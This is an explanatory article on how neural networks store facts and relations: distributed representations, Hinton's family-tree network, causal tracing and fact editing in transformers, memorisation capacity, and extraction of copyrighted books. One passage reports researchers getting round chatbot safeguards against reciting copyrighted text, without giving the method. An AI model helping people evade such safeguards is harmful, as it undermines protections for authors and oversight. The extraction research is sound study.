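# How neural networks store concepts and relations, and whether a fact can be edited in the weights

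## What is stored in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program made of simple arithmetic units and the connections between them. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. They learn to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text, and in doing so they pick up many facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The model stores these facts, which no programmer entered, in the strengths of its connections, which are millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked how such numbers represent concepts and the relations between them. In the 2020s, they also began asking whether they could change a single fact in a trained model, to correct an error or remove private data, without changing anything else.

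### Units, weights and training

The units of a neural network do its arithmetic. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes all processing in such a system as units forming patterns of activation by exciting and inhibiting each other through connections that learning can modify.

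A weight is the number that gives the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations last only while the network processes one input. The pattern of activation for "chimpanzee" therefore exists only while the network is processing an input about chimpanzees. At other times, the network has only the weights that let it produce the pattern again.

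Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every possible next word, and a formula turns the mismatch with the word that really came next into one number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

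w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L the loss and η the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and training repeats it over the whole body of text. Modern methods also scale each weight's step using its recent gradients. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) compares the outcome to lossy compression, in which training turns the data into weights and determines what information is kept. No step assigns a fact to a specific location in the network.

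### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which treat text as a sequence of positions and pass it through a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar prompt about the Space Needle, in which the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position in the sentence.

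That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. A layer adds two things. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "Tower" can come to reflect "Eiffel" as well. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and "feed-forward layer" in some papers) then works on each position separately, with two weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at one position as

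new h = h + a + m, with m = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

where h is the running vector, a the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP layer. The input x is h + a after rescaling, W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, and σ is the fixed function that each unit applies to its sum.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model has stored the fact, it gives "Paris" a high probability. For the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle", which fell to 0.001 when they added random noise to the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the stack add stored information about the tower to the vector at "Tower", and that attention in later layers copies that information to the last position.

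Researchers write a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location as a fact triple of subject, relation and object: (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Editing the fact means changing the weights so that the model behaves as though the triple were, for example, (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) sets a strict aim, that the edit should change nothing else in the model's knowledge. A model's input is sentences, not triples, and "is located in" and "is situated in" express the same relation in different tokens. Anyone who tests an edit therefore has to try several wordings before concluding that the fact itself has changed.

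### One unit for each thing, or one pattern

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways in which units can stand for things. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. To represent eight animals, a local scheme needs eight units. A distributed scheme needs only three, because three units that are either on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns.

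| Animal | Local: eight units | Distributed: ape, African, heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| Gibbon | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Orangutan | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Meerkat | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Hippopotamus | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Raccoon | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Tiger | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

The names "ape", "African" and "heavy" are for the reader's convenience; training doesn't name the units. In the distributed scheme, chimpanzee and gorilla share the first two units and differ only in the third. In the local scheme, they share no active units, so a chimpanzee is no more similar to a gorilla than to a tiger.

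Hinton and colleagues asked what happens when such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In the three-unit scheme, this fact can be represented by adding an output unit for "likes onions", with all its incoming weights at 0. Gradient descent raises the weights from the two units that are on for a chimpanzee. It doesn't change the third weight, because the third unit is off and its weight therefore has no effect on the error. If the first two weights rise to 0.5 each, the output for chimpanzee is 1. The output for gorilla is also 1, though the network was never taught whether gorillas like onions, and the outputs for gibbons, orangutans, meerkats and hippopotamuses are 0.5.

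Suppose gorillas in fact dislike onions. A single training step that brings the gorilla's output down to 0 subtracts one third from each of the three weights. This also lowers the chimpanzee's output from 1 to one third, so learning the second fact partly erases the first. If training keeps alternating between the two animals, the weights settle at 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives the right answer for both. The output for the orangutan, which was not used in training, ends at −0.5.

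Hinton and colleagues saw this spillover as mostly a virtue. A person who hears that chimpanzees like onions will also think it more likely that gorillas do. A distributed network makes the same generalisation automatically, whereas a local scheme needs an added process to spread activation from one animal's unit to its neighbours. When the facts are unrelated, the same effect is interference. Their remedy was to change a very large number of weights very slightly, so that the small changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. They also expected that a network which then learned that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions would treat the liking as specific to chimpanzees. That requires units that distinguish chimpanzees from the other apes. The three-unit scheme has too few units to do this, so it moves the whole weight onto "African" and predicts that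 meerkats and hippopotamuses like onions as much as chimpanzees do.

Something like the onion effect appears in current models. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris from three small language models and measured the damage to five other facts. In two of the models, the removal did the most damage to the location of the Louvre, which is also in Paris, and hardly affected a fact about insulin. In the third, the damage was broad, and the fact about the Colosseum was damaged more than the one about the Louvre. The paper is a single-author preprint covering six facts, and one of the two models that fit the pattern had only weakly learned those facts before the removal, so the results are more an illustration of the mechanism than a measurement of it.

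Distributed storage can be confined to part of a network. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A researcher can therefore show that a region of a network matters for facts without being able to locate an individual fact within it.

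### What it can mean to find a fact

People who say they have found where a model stores a fact may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

People who say a network stores a fact in a particular place may mean the point in a run at which the fact is read out and the answer becomes available. Meng and colleagues looked for this point with causal tracing, a test that damages the input and then restores single activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two sites stood out. One was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the MLP layers contributed most of the effect. The other was the last layers at the end of the prompt, where attention contributed most. Both sites are in the flow of activations, so drawing conclusions about the weights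 takes a further inference.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing where a fact is stored helps predict where it can be edited, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit took hold, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%. The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues rewrote a matrix in a middle layer. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, instead trained new facts into Llama-3.1-8B through small add-on matrices. When they confined these matrices to one part of the network, the late layers did best and the early ones did poorly. Putting them in all layers did better still, with 89.6% accuracy on direct and reworded questions.

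Another way to locate a fact is to find where damage destroys it, but damage can hit either the content or the route to it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a network with a memory and a separate routing part that selects what to use from it. Setting either part to zero brought recall close to zero. The same doubt applies to a result in *AI Engram* by Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), who removed facts about invented authors from Llama-3.2-1B. Their removal worked about as well when they limited it to the "gate" matrix of the MLP layers and the query and key matrices of attention, and it failed when they left those out. Query and key matrices determine which positions attention draws on, and the gate determines how much of each MLP unit's signal gets through, so the method may have cut the route to the facts and left some of the content in place. Damage to a distributed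 network also tends to cause scattered errors rather than erase a single item. When Hinton and colleagues removed one of the 20 middle units from a small network trained on 20 words, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words, and lost no word completely.

The last question is where in the network training stored the fact. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) approaches it by splitting the change in loss on a given text into contributions from single training examples and single groups of weights. For passages that the Pythia models can recite word for word, the lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. The study relies on simulated training steps at saved checkpoints, and it covers verbatim text, which may not behave like a fact that a model can state in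 many wordings. Kwon and colleagues write that their method isolates a part of the finished network that works as the memory, but does not reconstruct what training changed when the model learned the fact.

These studies used different models and different kinds of memory, which may explain some of the differences in their results. Researchers have described storage in four ways. In the shared-structure view, which goes back to Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), a network stores the relations between concepts in weights that many concepts share, without a name for any relation. In the address view, the first matrix of an MLP layer computes a key for the subject and the second retrieves the fact, so an editor can rewrite that entry. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still starts from this view. In the spread-out view, each fact depends on many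 weights that also serve other facts, and no single place holds it. In the learned-features view, a network represents more features than it has units (superposition), so single units mix several meanings. The right thing to edit is then a direction in activation space, and a separate method has to extract that direction.

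## Books, databases and networks compared as stores of knowledge

A trained network differs from a book or a database in ways that affect whether anyone can correct it. The table compares a printed reference book, a normalised database (one designed to avoid repetition), and a language model.

| Property | Printed book | Normalised database | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone finds an item | By page, with an index | By a query that names a table and a key | By running an input through the weights, which computes an answer |
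| How often the store repeats an item | As often as the text needs it | Once, with pointers from other records | Unknown, since there are no entries to count |
| Whether concepts need names | Yes, words | Yes, for every table and column | No |
| How the store records relations | In sentences | In columns and pointers between tables | In weights, in a form that researchers dispute |
| Whether it keeps the source | Often, in notes and a bibliography | Only if the designer added a field for it | No |
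| How someone corrects an item | With an erratum or a new edition | By changing one field | By more training or a direct change to the weights |

### Renaming a capital city

If the United States renamed Washington, D.C., to Franklin, an encyclopedia's editor would have to find the old name on hundreds of pages, including the entry for the city, the lives of presidents, and articles on museums and treaties. A search for "Washington" would also turn up the state and the first president, whose names should stay the same. Some mentions of the city should also keep the old name, such as those in accounts of the 1963 March on Washington. If the editor missed a page, the new edition would contradict itself. Copies already on people's shelves would stay out of date regardless.

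The usual kind of database goes back to Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, who proposed in 1970 that data should be stored in tables whose rows refer to one another by their values. Each row describes one thing and has a key, a value that no other row in the table has. Over the next few years Codd worked out rules, which he called normalisation, for dividing data among tables so that each fact is stored in one place. A careless table of embassies might give the host city's name and country in every row, so that "Washington, United States" appears once for each embassy there. A normalised database has a separate table of cities, where row 17 might hold the name "Washington" and the country, and each embassy's row holds only the number 17. If someone changes the name in row 17 to "Franklin", every query that looks up the city through that number returns the new name. The state of Washington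 has its own row in another table, so the change doesn't affect it. Normalisation doesn't cover free text, so if a field holds a paragraph about the city's history, someone still has to read it to find what needs changing.

A neural network has no database row where a city's name can be changed. If Washington, D.C., were renamed Franklin, an edited model would have to complete "The capital of the United States is" with "Franklin", say that the White House is in Franklin, and name the right country when asked what Franklin is the capital of. It would also have to still answer correctly about Washington state, President Washington and the 1963 March on Washington. Replacing the vector for the token "Washington" would not work, because the city, the state and the president share that vector, and only later layers use context to tell them apart. The edit has to change weights that act after the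 model has made that distinction, and it has to work in every context where the model now predicts the city's old name. The four views of storage differ on whether a few weights control all those contexts.

### Storing each thing once

Programmers call the ideal behind row 17 "Don't Repeat Yourself". Evans and Collins (2013), in *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks*, made it one of five design criteria for a semantic network, a diagram of nodes for ideas and links between them. Most semantic networks label each link, such as "is a" or "is in". Evans and Collins wanted a design that real neurons could carry out, and neurons have no labels and only one general sort of connection. They therefore required that a node get its meaning from the nodes and outside events it links with, that every distinct idea have its own node, and that links have a direction and a weight but no meaning of their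 own. The network still had to express relations and avoid excessive duplication.

Evans and Collins solved this by making each relation a node as well. In "flower #217 is in garden #11", one node stands for this particular case of being in something. It links to the flower, the garden, and a single node for the general relation "includes/is within". The general node's links define what the relation means, so the definition occurs only once, however many flowers are in gardens. For the capital, one general node would define "capital of" and a separate node would stand for the American case. Evans and Collins accept that this takes many more nodes than usual. Without the general nodes, they argue, a network could learn a correction to a concept only slowly and inflexibly, if at all, because it would have to relearn the correction at every copy. They allow duplicates only if there are strong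 reasons for them and a mechanism to keep the copies consistent.

This design stores each concept once, but gradient descent has no rule that enforces this. Training rewards good predictions, even if the weights duplicate a concept many times to make them. The design does show that a system can store a concept once without naming it, although someone used to databases might assume that names are necessary.

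Ordinary English text uses more letters than its information requires. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English passages letter by letter. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Shannon estimated that readers who can see up to 100 preceding letters need only about one bit per letter, which makes English roughly 75% redundant. This redundancy lets a reader work out the intended word despite a misprint. A book that states the same fact on many pages is more redundant still, but Shannon's estimate misses most of that repetition because it is based on at most 100 preceding letters.

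Training a model to predict the next token also makes it better at compressing text, because an encoder can write a token that the model predicts with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) traces to Shannon the observation that a more accurate model of English compresses text into fewer bits. A network removes some repetition by learning what usually follows what, whereas a database designer following Codd's rules removes it by naming the tables and deciding what goes in each.

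### A map, a blurry image and a card catalogue

Kevin Kelly (2026), in *Latent Space as a New Medium*, likens a language model to a small zip file of human knowledge. He describes latent space as a map on which every concept is a direction. Dogs and cats each have their own direction, and they share others for fur, ears and tails. He attributes the model's small size to this sharing, since most of what is true of dogs is true of mammals generally. A direction does not need a name, and Kelly expects models trained on cell images or traffic videos to form categories for patterns that no human has noticed. He thinks artists and scientists could explore these spaces as a new medium. He also writes that training discards the books and keeps only the directions. A model can quote famous lines from Shakespeare, but it does not contain the texts of the plays.

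Kelly also wrongly says that the directions are the model's parameters. A parameter is a single number, nearly always a weight, while a direction is a pattern across many activations, so having a trillion parameters doesn't mean a model has a trillion attributes.

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image format that makes files smaller by discarding detail. He argued that ChatGPT likewise keeps much of the information on the web, but only as an approximation of the original text. The loss doesn't show because the approximation is grammatical. Chiang recalled Xerox photocopiers whose compression produced readable but incorrect numbers, a worse fault than a visible blur. He also attributed hallucinations, the false or nonsensical answers that models give to factual questions, to compression.

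*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a blog about the theory of computation, argued that language models compress text differently from a blurry JPEG. The post treats everything people have written as a random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds randomness back to produce a version of the original. This analogy fits a model's ability to write new sonnets better than the blurry image does, but it is less useful for explaining how a model gives the name of a capital, because only one answer is right.

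Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, focus less on compression than on what people use models for. They class models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as a means for people to use information that others have accumulated, and reject the view that models are intelligent agents in the making. Their co-author Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, develops the comparison in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He calls models a new form of information retrieval and compares them with library card catalogues. He argues that someone who has a model write a job application is in an indirect relationship with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier ones. He also gives a statistical reason for the loss of detail. To respond to a new prompt, a model has to treat different-looking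 contexts as similar, and in doing so it ignores distinctions between them.

A model resembles a library catalogue in its social role but not in how it stores knowledge, because it has no equivalent of the cards that record each book's author and shelf.

### How much a weight can hold

Kelly and Chiang both believe that the exact texts are gone. One way to check is to measure how much information the weights can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on English biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random. Because they had generated the facts, they could count the information exactly. One of 67,200 possible birth dates carries about 16 bits, and one of 300 universities about 8. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but the employer's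 headquarters determined it, so it added nothing to the count. Codd's rules would move that city from the table of people to a table of employers for the same reason. Each person's facts come to about 47 bits, not counting the name and pronoun.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the accuracy of a trained model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wordings, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Models without MLP layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so this capacity isn't specific to one type of layer. Rounding each weight to 8 bits didn't reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

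At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, texts they put at no more than 20.5 billion words in total. Their estimate covers only the facts in these texts. Storing the wording would take more than 100 billion bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per letter. The estimate also assumes clean training data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from useless text, the capacity for useful facts presented 100 times each fell by a factor of 20. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, since Wikidata records a vast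 number of facts that no textbook mentions.

Morris and colleagues took out meaning altogether. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and nothing in one string helps to predict another. The amount memorised is then

memorised bits = N · S · log₂ V − L

where N is the number of strings, S the length of each, V the size of the vocabulary and L the number of bits that an encoder needs for the same strings when it can use the model's predictions. As N grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused for storage.

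They then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. The models memorised individual samples until they were full. Once the data exceeded their capacity, their predictions on unseen text began to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between samples to save room, which would mean that Kelly's shared attributes arise partly from a lack of room. With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from the training text no more often than unseen passages, so the successful completions were good predictions rather than stored text.

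These figures limit how much text a model can store word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model has room for about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. A token is about four letters long and carries about four bits at Shannon's rate. Even if the model stored nothing else, it could hold at most about a two-thousandth of its training text word for word, so Kelly and Chiang are right about nearly all of the text.

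By the same arithmetic, though, a single book would fit easily. A novel of 80,000 words has about 440,000 letters and takes about as many bits to store. A model with 70 billion parameters would have room for about 250 billion bits. The novel would use about two millionths of that, so lack of space can't rule out the model containing a copy of any particular book.

### Books that models can recite

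Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whether such copies exist. They used 14 models whose weights anyone can download and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have trained on. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each stop they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

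p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, multiplying these probabilities gives the passage a probability of only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. By the compression measure, someone who has the model needs only about 10 more bits to reconstruct a passage at that threshold, compared with about 200 bits at Shannon's rate.

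Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, was the main exception. Memorised passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43% of the book lay in passages that the model would continue correctly at least half the time. But they covered under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. These differences don't show in the average, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3. Model size doesn't fully explain how much is memorised, since Llama's memorised passages covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while those of two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, covered 4% and 6%.

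To check whether these were lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, while a program supplied only the chapter headings. The resulting text had a similarity of 0.992 to the book, where 1 is identical.

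Commercial chatbots add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of these chatbots would reproduce 13 books in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of each book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but the researchers first had to get round the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between the systems, so the figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a poor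 measure of how much of the book its weights hold. Most runs on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

Some of the output looked more like Chiang's approximation. GPT-4.1 could recite the first chapter of one book, but when asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it could only paraphrase. It wrote the opening scene with the right characters and events, but no stretch of text matched the original for long enough to count.

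Repetition in the training text is probably much of the reason. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a text occurs in the training data and the length of the prompt. Quotations from popular books, and whole copies of them, are all over the web. Shakespeare's plays are therefore a poor example for Kelly's claim, because few texts have more copies online. His claim holds in a narrow sense, since the weights contain no string of characters that a search program could find, and the text comes out only when someone runs the model on a suitable prompt. But a model that can return 96% of a novel when given its opening has stored the novel for most practical purposes. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court held that a memorised text inside a model can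 infringe copyright as a copy, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

### What becomes of the source

A book's title page gives the author and date, and its notes often show where the author found the information. If a source turns out to be wrong, a reader can see which statements depended on it. A database can include an extra column for the source of each row, so its keeper can delete every row that came from a discredited source.

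Training doesn't record the source of each fact, as a database can in a column. If an encyclopedia and a forum post both name the capital of a country, training on each slightly changes many of the same weights. Each final weight is its starting value plus the sum of all such changes, and the separate contributions can't be recovered from that sum. A model may still name a source when asked, but it produces the name in the same way as any other text, and the name can be wrong.

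Even when a model recites a text word for word, the recitation doesn't show which source the model learned it from. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could recite a few passages, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Coates quotes both, and both are widely available on the web. The seven largest models in the study had memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, each of which contains famous quotations, but some of those models may never have been trained on the novel.

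Labels in the training text affect what a model stores. In the experiment where useless text cut capacity by a factor of 20, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, similar to the domain name on a web page. With the token, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. The models had learned, without explicit instruction, which label marked text worth storing. However, the experiment measured how much they stored, not whether they could identify which passage a given fact came from.

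Researchers who have both the weights and the training data can recover part of the connection between a model's output and its training documents. Shalizi points to influence functions, which estimate, for one output at a time, how it would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less. After the renaming of the capital, a database keeper could list every record that came from an out-of-date gazetteer. A model's developer would have to test its answers to find the ones that depend on that gazetteer. The developer could instead have the model look up current documents and cite them as it answers, but the old name would remain in the weights.

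## The view that networks store relations in shared structure without names

In the shared-structure view, training gives similar concepts similar patterns of activation, and the weights that act on those patterns handle the same relation for many concepts. The weights that store family relations, for example, would mostly encode regularities that hold for all families, and few would serve only one fact. The strongest evidence for this view is that networks can correctly answer questions about facts that were missing from their training, which would be impossible if they only stored a list of facts.

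### The family-tree network

Hinton gave the classic demonstration in 1986. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. In the English tree, Colin and Charlotte are the children of Victoria and James. Their aunts are Margaret, who is married to Victoria's brother, and Jennifer, who is James's sister. Hinton used 12 relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The two trees contain 104 facts, counting "Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer" as one.

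The network's input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. Hinton asked for Colin's aunts by turning on the units for "Colin" and "aunt". This input is a local representation, so it doesn't encode anyone's age or nationality. The 24 person units feed into a group of only six units, too few for each person to have their own. The relation units feed into another group of six. Both groups feed into 12 middle units, which feed through six more into 24 output units, one for each person. In the correct output for Colin's aunts, the units for Margaret and Jennifer are on and the other 22 are off.

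Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 passes. By the end it got all 100 right, with outputs above 0.8 for the correct people and below 0.2 for everyone else. It could have reached a negligible error in 573 passes. The longer training steadily shrank all the weights by small amounts, which left only the useful ones large and made them easier to interpret.

He then examined the weights from the 24 people to the first group of six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the person's branch of the family. None of these properties was in the input. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the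 other.

None of the six units for people encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that each relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, so knowing the sex of the person in the question doesn't help. One of the six units for relations only predicted the sex of the answer. Encoding the person's sex would have been more useful if he had included a relation such as "spouse". Training had therefore kept the properties that helped with these particular questions, which were not always the ones a person would think of first.

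Hinton tested the network on the four remaining facts. He trained it twice, starting from different random weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple associations between people would have given the wrong answers, because the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers during training. In every test the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as expected if the two families shared most of their weights.

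Eight test answers are little evidence for a theory of memory. Paccanaro and Hinton later acknowledged, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training.

### How one micro-inference serves many facts

Such a network learns rules that Hinton called micro-inferences, which infer a property of the answer from some properties of the person and the relation. In his example, a unit turns on when the person is old and the relation joins people of the same age, as "husband" does in these conventional families. The unit then turns on the property "old" in the answer, which rules out everyone who is young but doesn't identify the husband.

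Three micro-inferences of this kind are enough to settle the generation of the answer for every fact in the two trees:

| Relation | Generation of the answer | Facts served |
|---|---|---|
| Husband, wife, brother, sister | The same as the person's | 32 |
| Father, mother, uncle, aunt | One generation older | 32 |
| Son, daughter, nephew, niece | One generation younger | 40 |

Another rule, that relatives have the same nationality, applies to all 104 facts. The rules for generation, nationality and sex narrow the candidates for Colin's aunts from 24 people to Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer, and a further rule has to exclude Victoria, who is his mother. Hinton described the properties that his network had learned but not its individual rules, so the trained network may have used a different set of rules.

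The rules also apply to new people. Hinton imagined giving the network enough information about a new person, Jane, for it to represent her as old. If then queried for her husband, the network would predict an old man, although it had learned nothing about her marriage.

Hinton and colleagues also concluded that if recalling a fact means inferring the most plausible answer from many small rules, there is no sharp line between remembering something and reconstructing it. True and false memories are both patterns that the weights support, and the network may produce them in the same way. The weights support a true memory because the network has met it before, and a false one because of how they store other things. On this account, a language model that invents a plausible birthplace for a real person is using the same process that gives the right birthplace for someone else.

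Hinton compared the learning process to science. Chemists group very different substances as acids, salts and bases because those terms let them state general laws, and they refine the terms when they find exceptions. He acknowledged that there was no general theory of how to generalise from examples, so he could show only that the network's answers agreed with the structure people see in a family.

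### Relations as matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton simplified the idea. They represented each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying Colin's vector by the "aunt" matrix should give a vector close to that of one of his aunts:

R · a ≈ b

Here a is the vector for the person in the question, R is the matrix for the relation, and b is the vector for the answer. The same matrix R applies to everyone who has an aunt.

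Their program learned the vectors and matrices together. If it had only made R · a as close as possible to b, all the numbers would have shrunk to zero, where every answer is trivially close. At the start of training, the program therefore raised the probability of the right answer relative to all the others:

P(b | R · a) = exp(−‖R · a − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖R · a − v‖²)

The sum runs over the vectors v of all the people, and ‖ ‖ means distance. During training, the program gradually reduced the sum's influence until it was only moving R · a towards b.

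The trees contain 112 facts if each aunt and uncle is counted separately. The method usually got all of them right even when 28 were missing from its training. After training on 143 of 430 arithmetic facts such as "7 plus 3 is 10", it could complete all 430. Paccanaro and Hinton pointed out that a fair test should include questions with no answer, such as who is the father of Christopher, who belongs to the oldest generation in the tree. After they added a second stage of training for these questions, the method nearly always answered "don't know" when it should.

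Paccanaro and Hinton required each relation to be a matrix, whereas no one builds this requirement into a language model. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in trained language models anyway. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they took the vector s at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the vector o in the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated arithmetic lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues replaced all of it with one formula for each relation:

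o ≈ β · W · s + b

To find W, they measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s moves slightly. W is the average of the resulting table, called a Jacobian, over eight example subjects. The vector b is the average of what remains, and β is a constant that scales W because the changes calculated with it are otherwise too small. If the formula works, W and b together represent the relation "plays the instrument", and they apply to a tuba player as well as to Miles Davis.

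The researchers tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and counted how often it gave the same next token as the whole model. For 48% of the relations, it matched the model for most subjects. It did worst where the answers were names of people or companies. For the heads of companies, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the right person for 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. The formula also failed when they applied it to the subject's vector from before the first layer, so the early layers must add information about the subject before any such map can work.

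Agreement alone doesn't show that the model uses anything like the formula. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the formula backwards to calculate what change in the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar", then made that change while the model was running. For almost all the relations, such changes produced the intended answer more often than the formula had correctly predicted the model's answers. The changes altered an activation and left the weights as they were.

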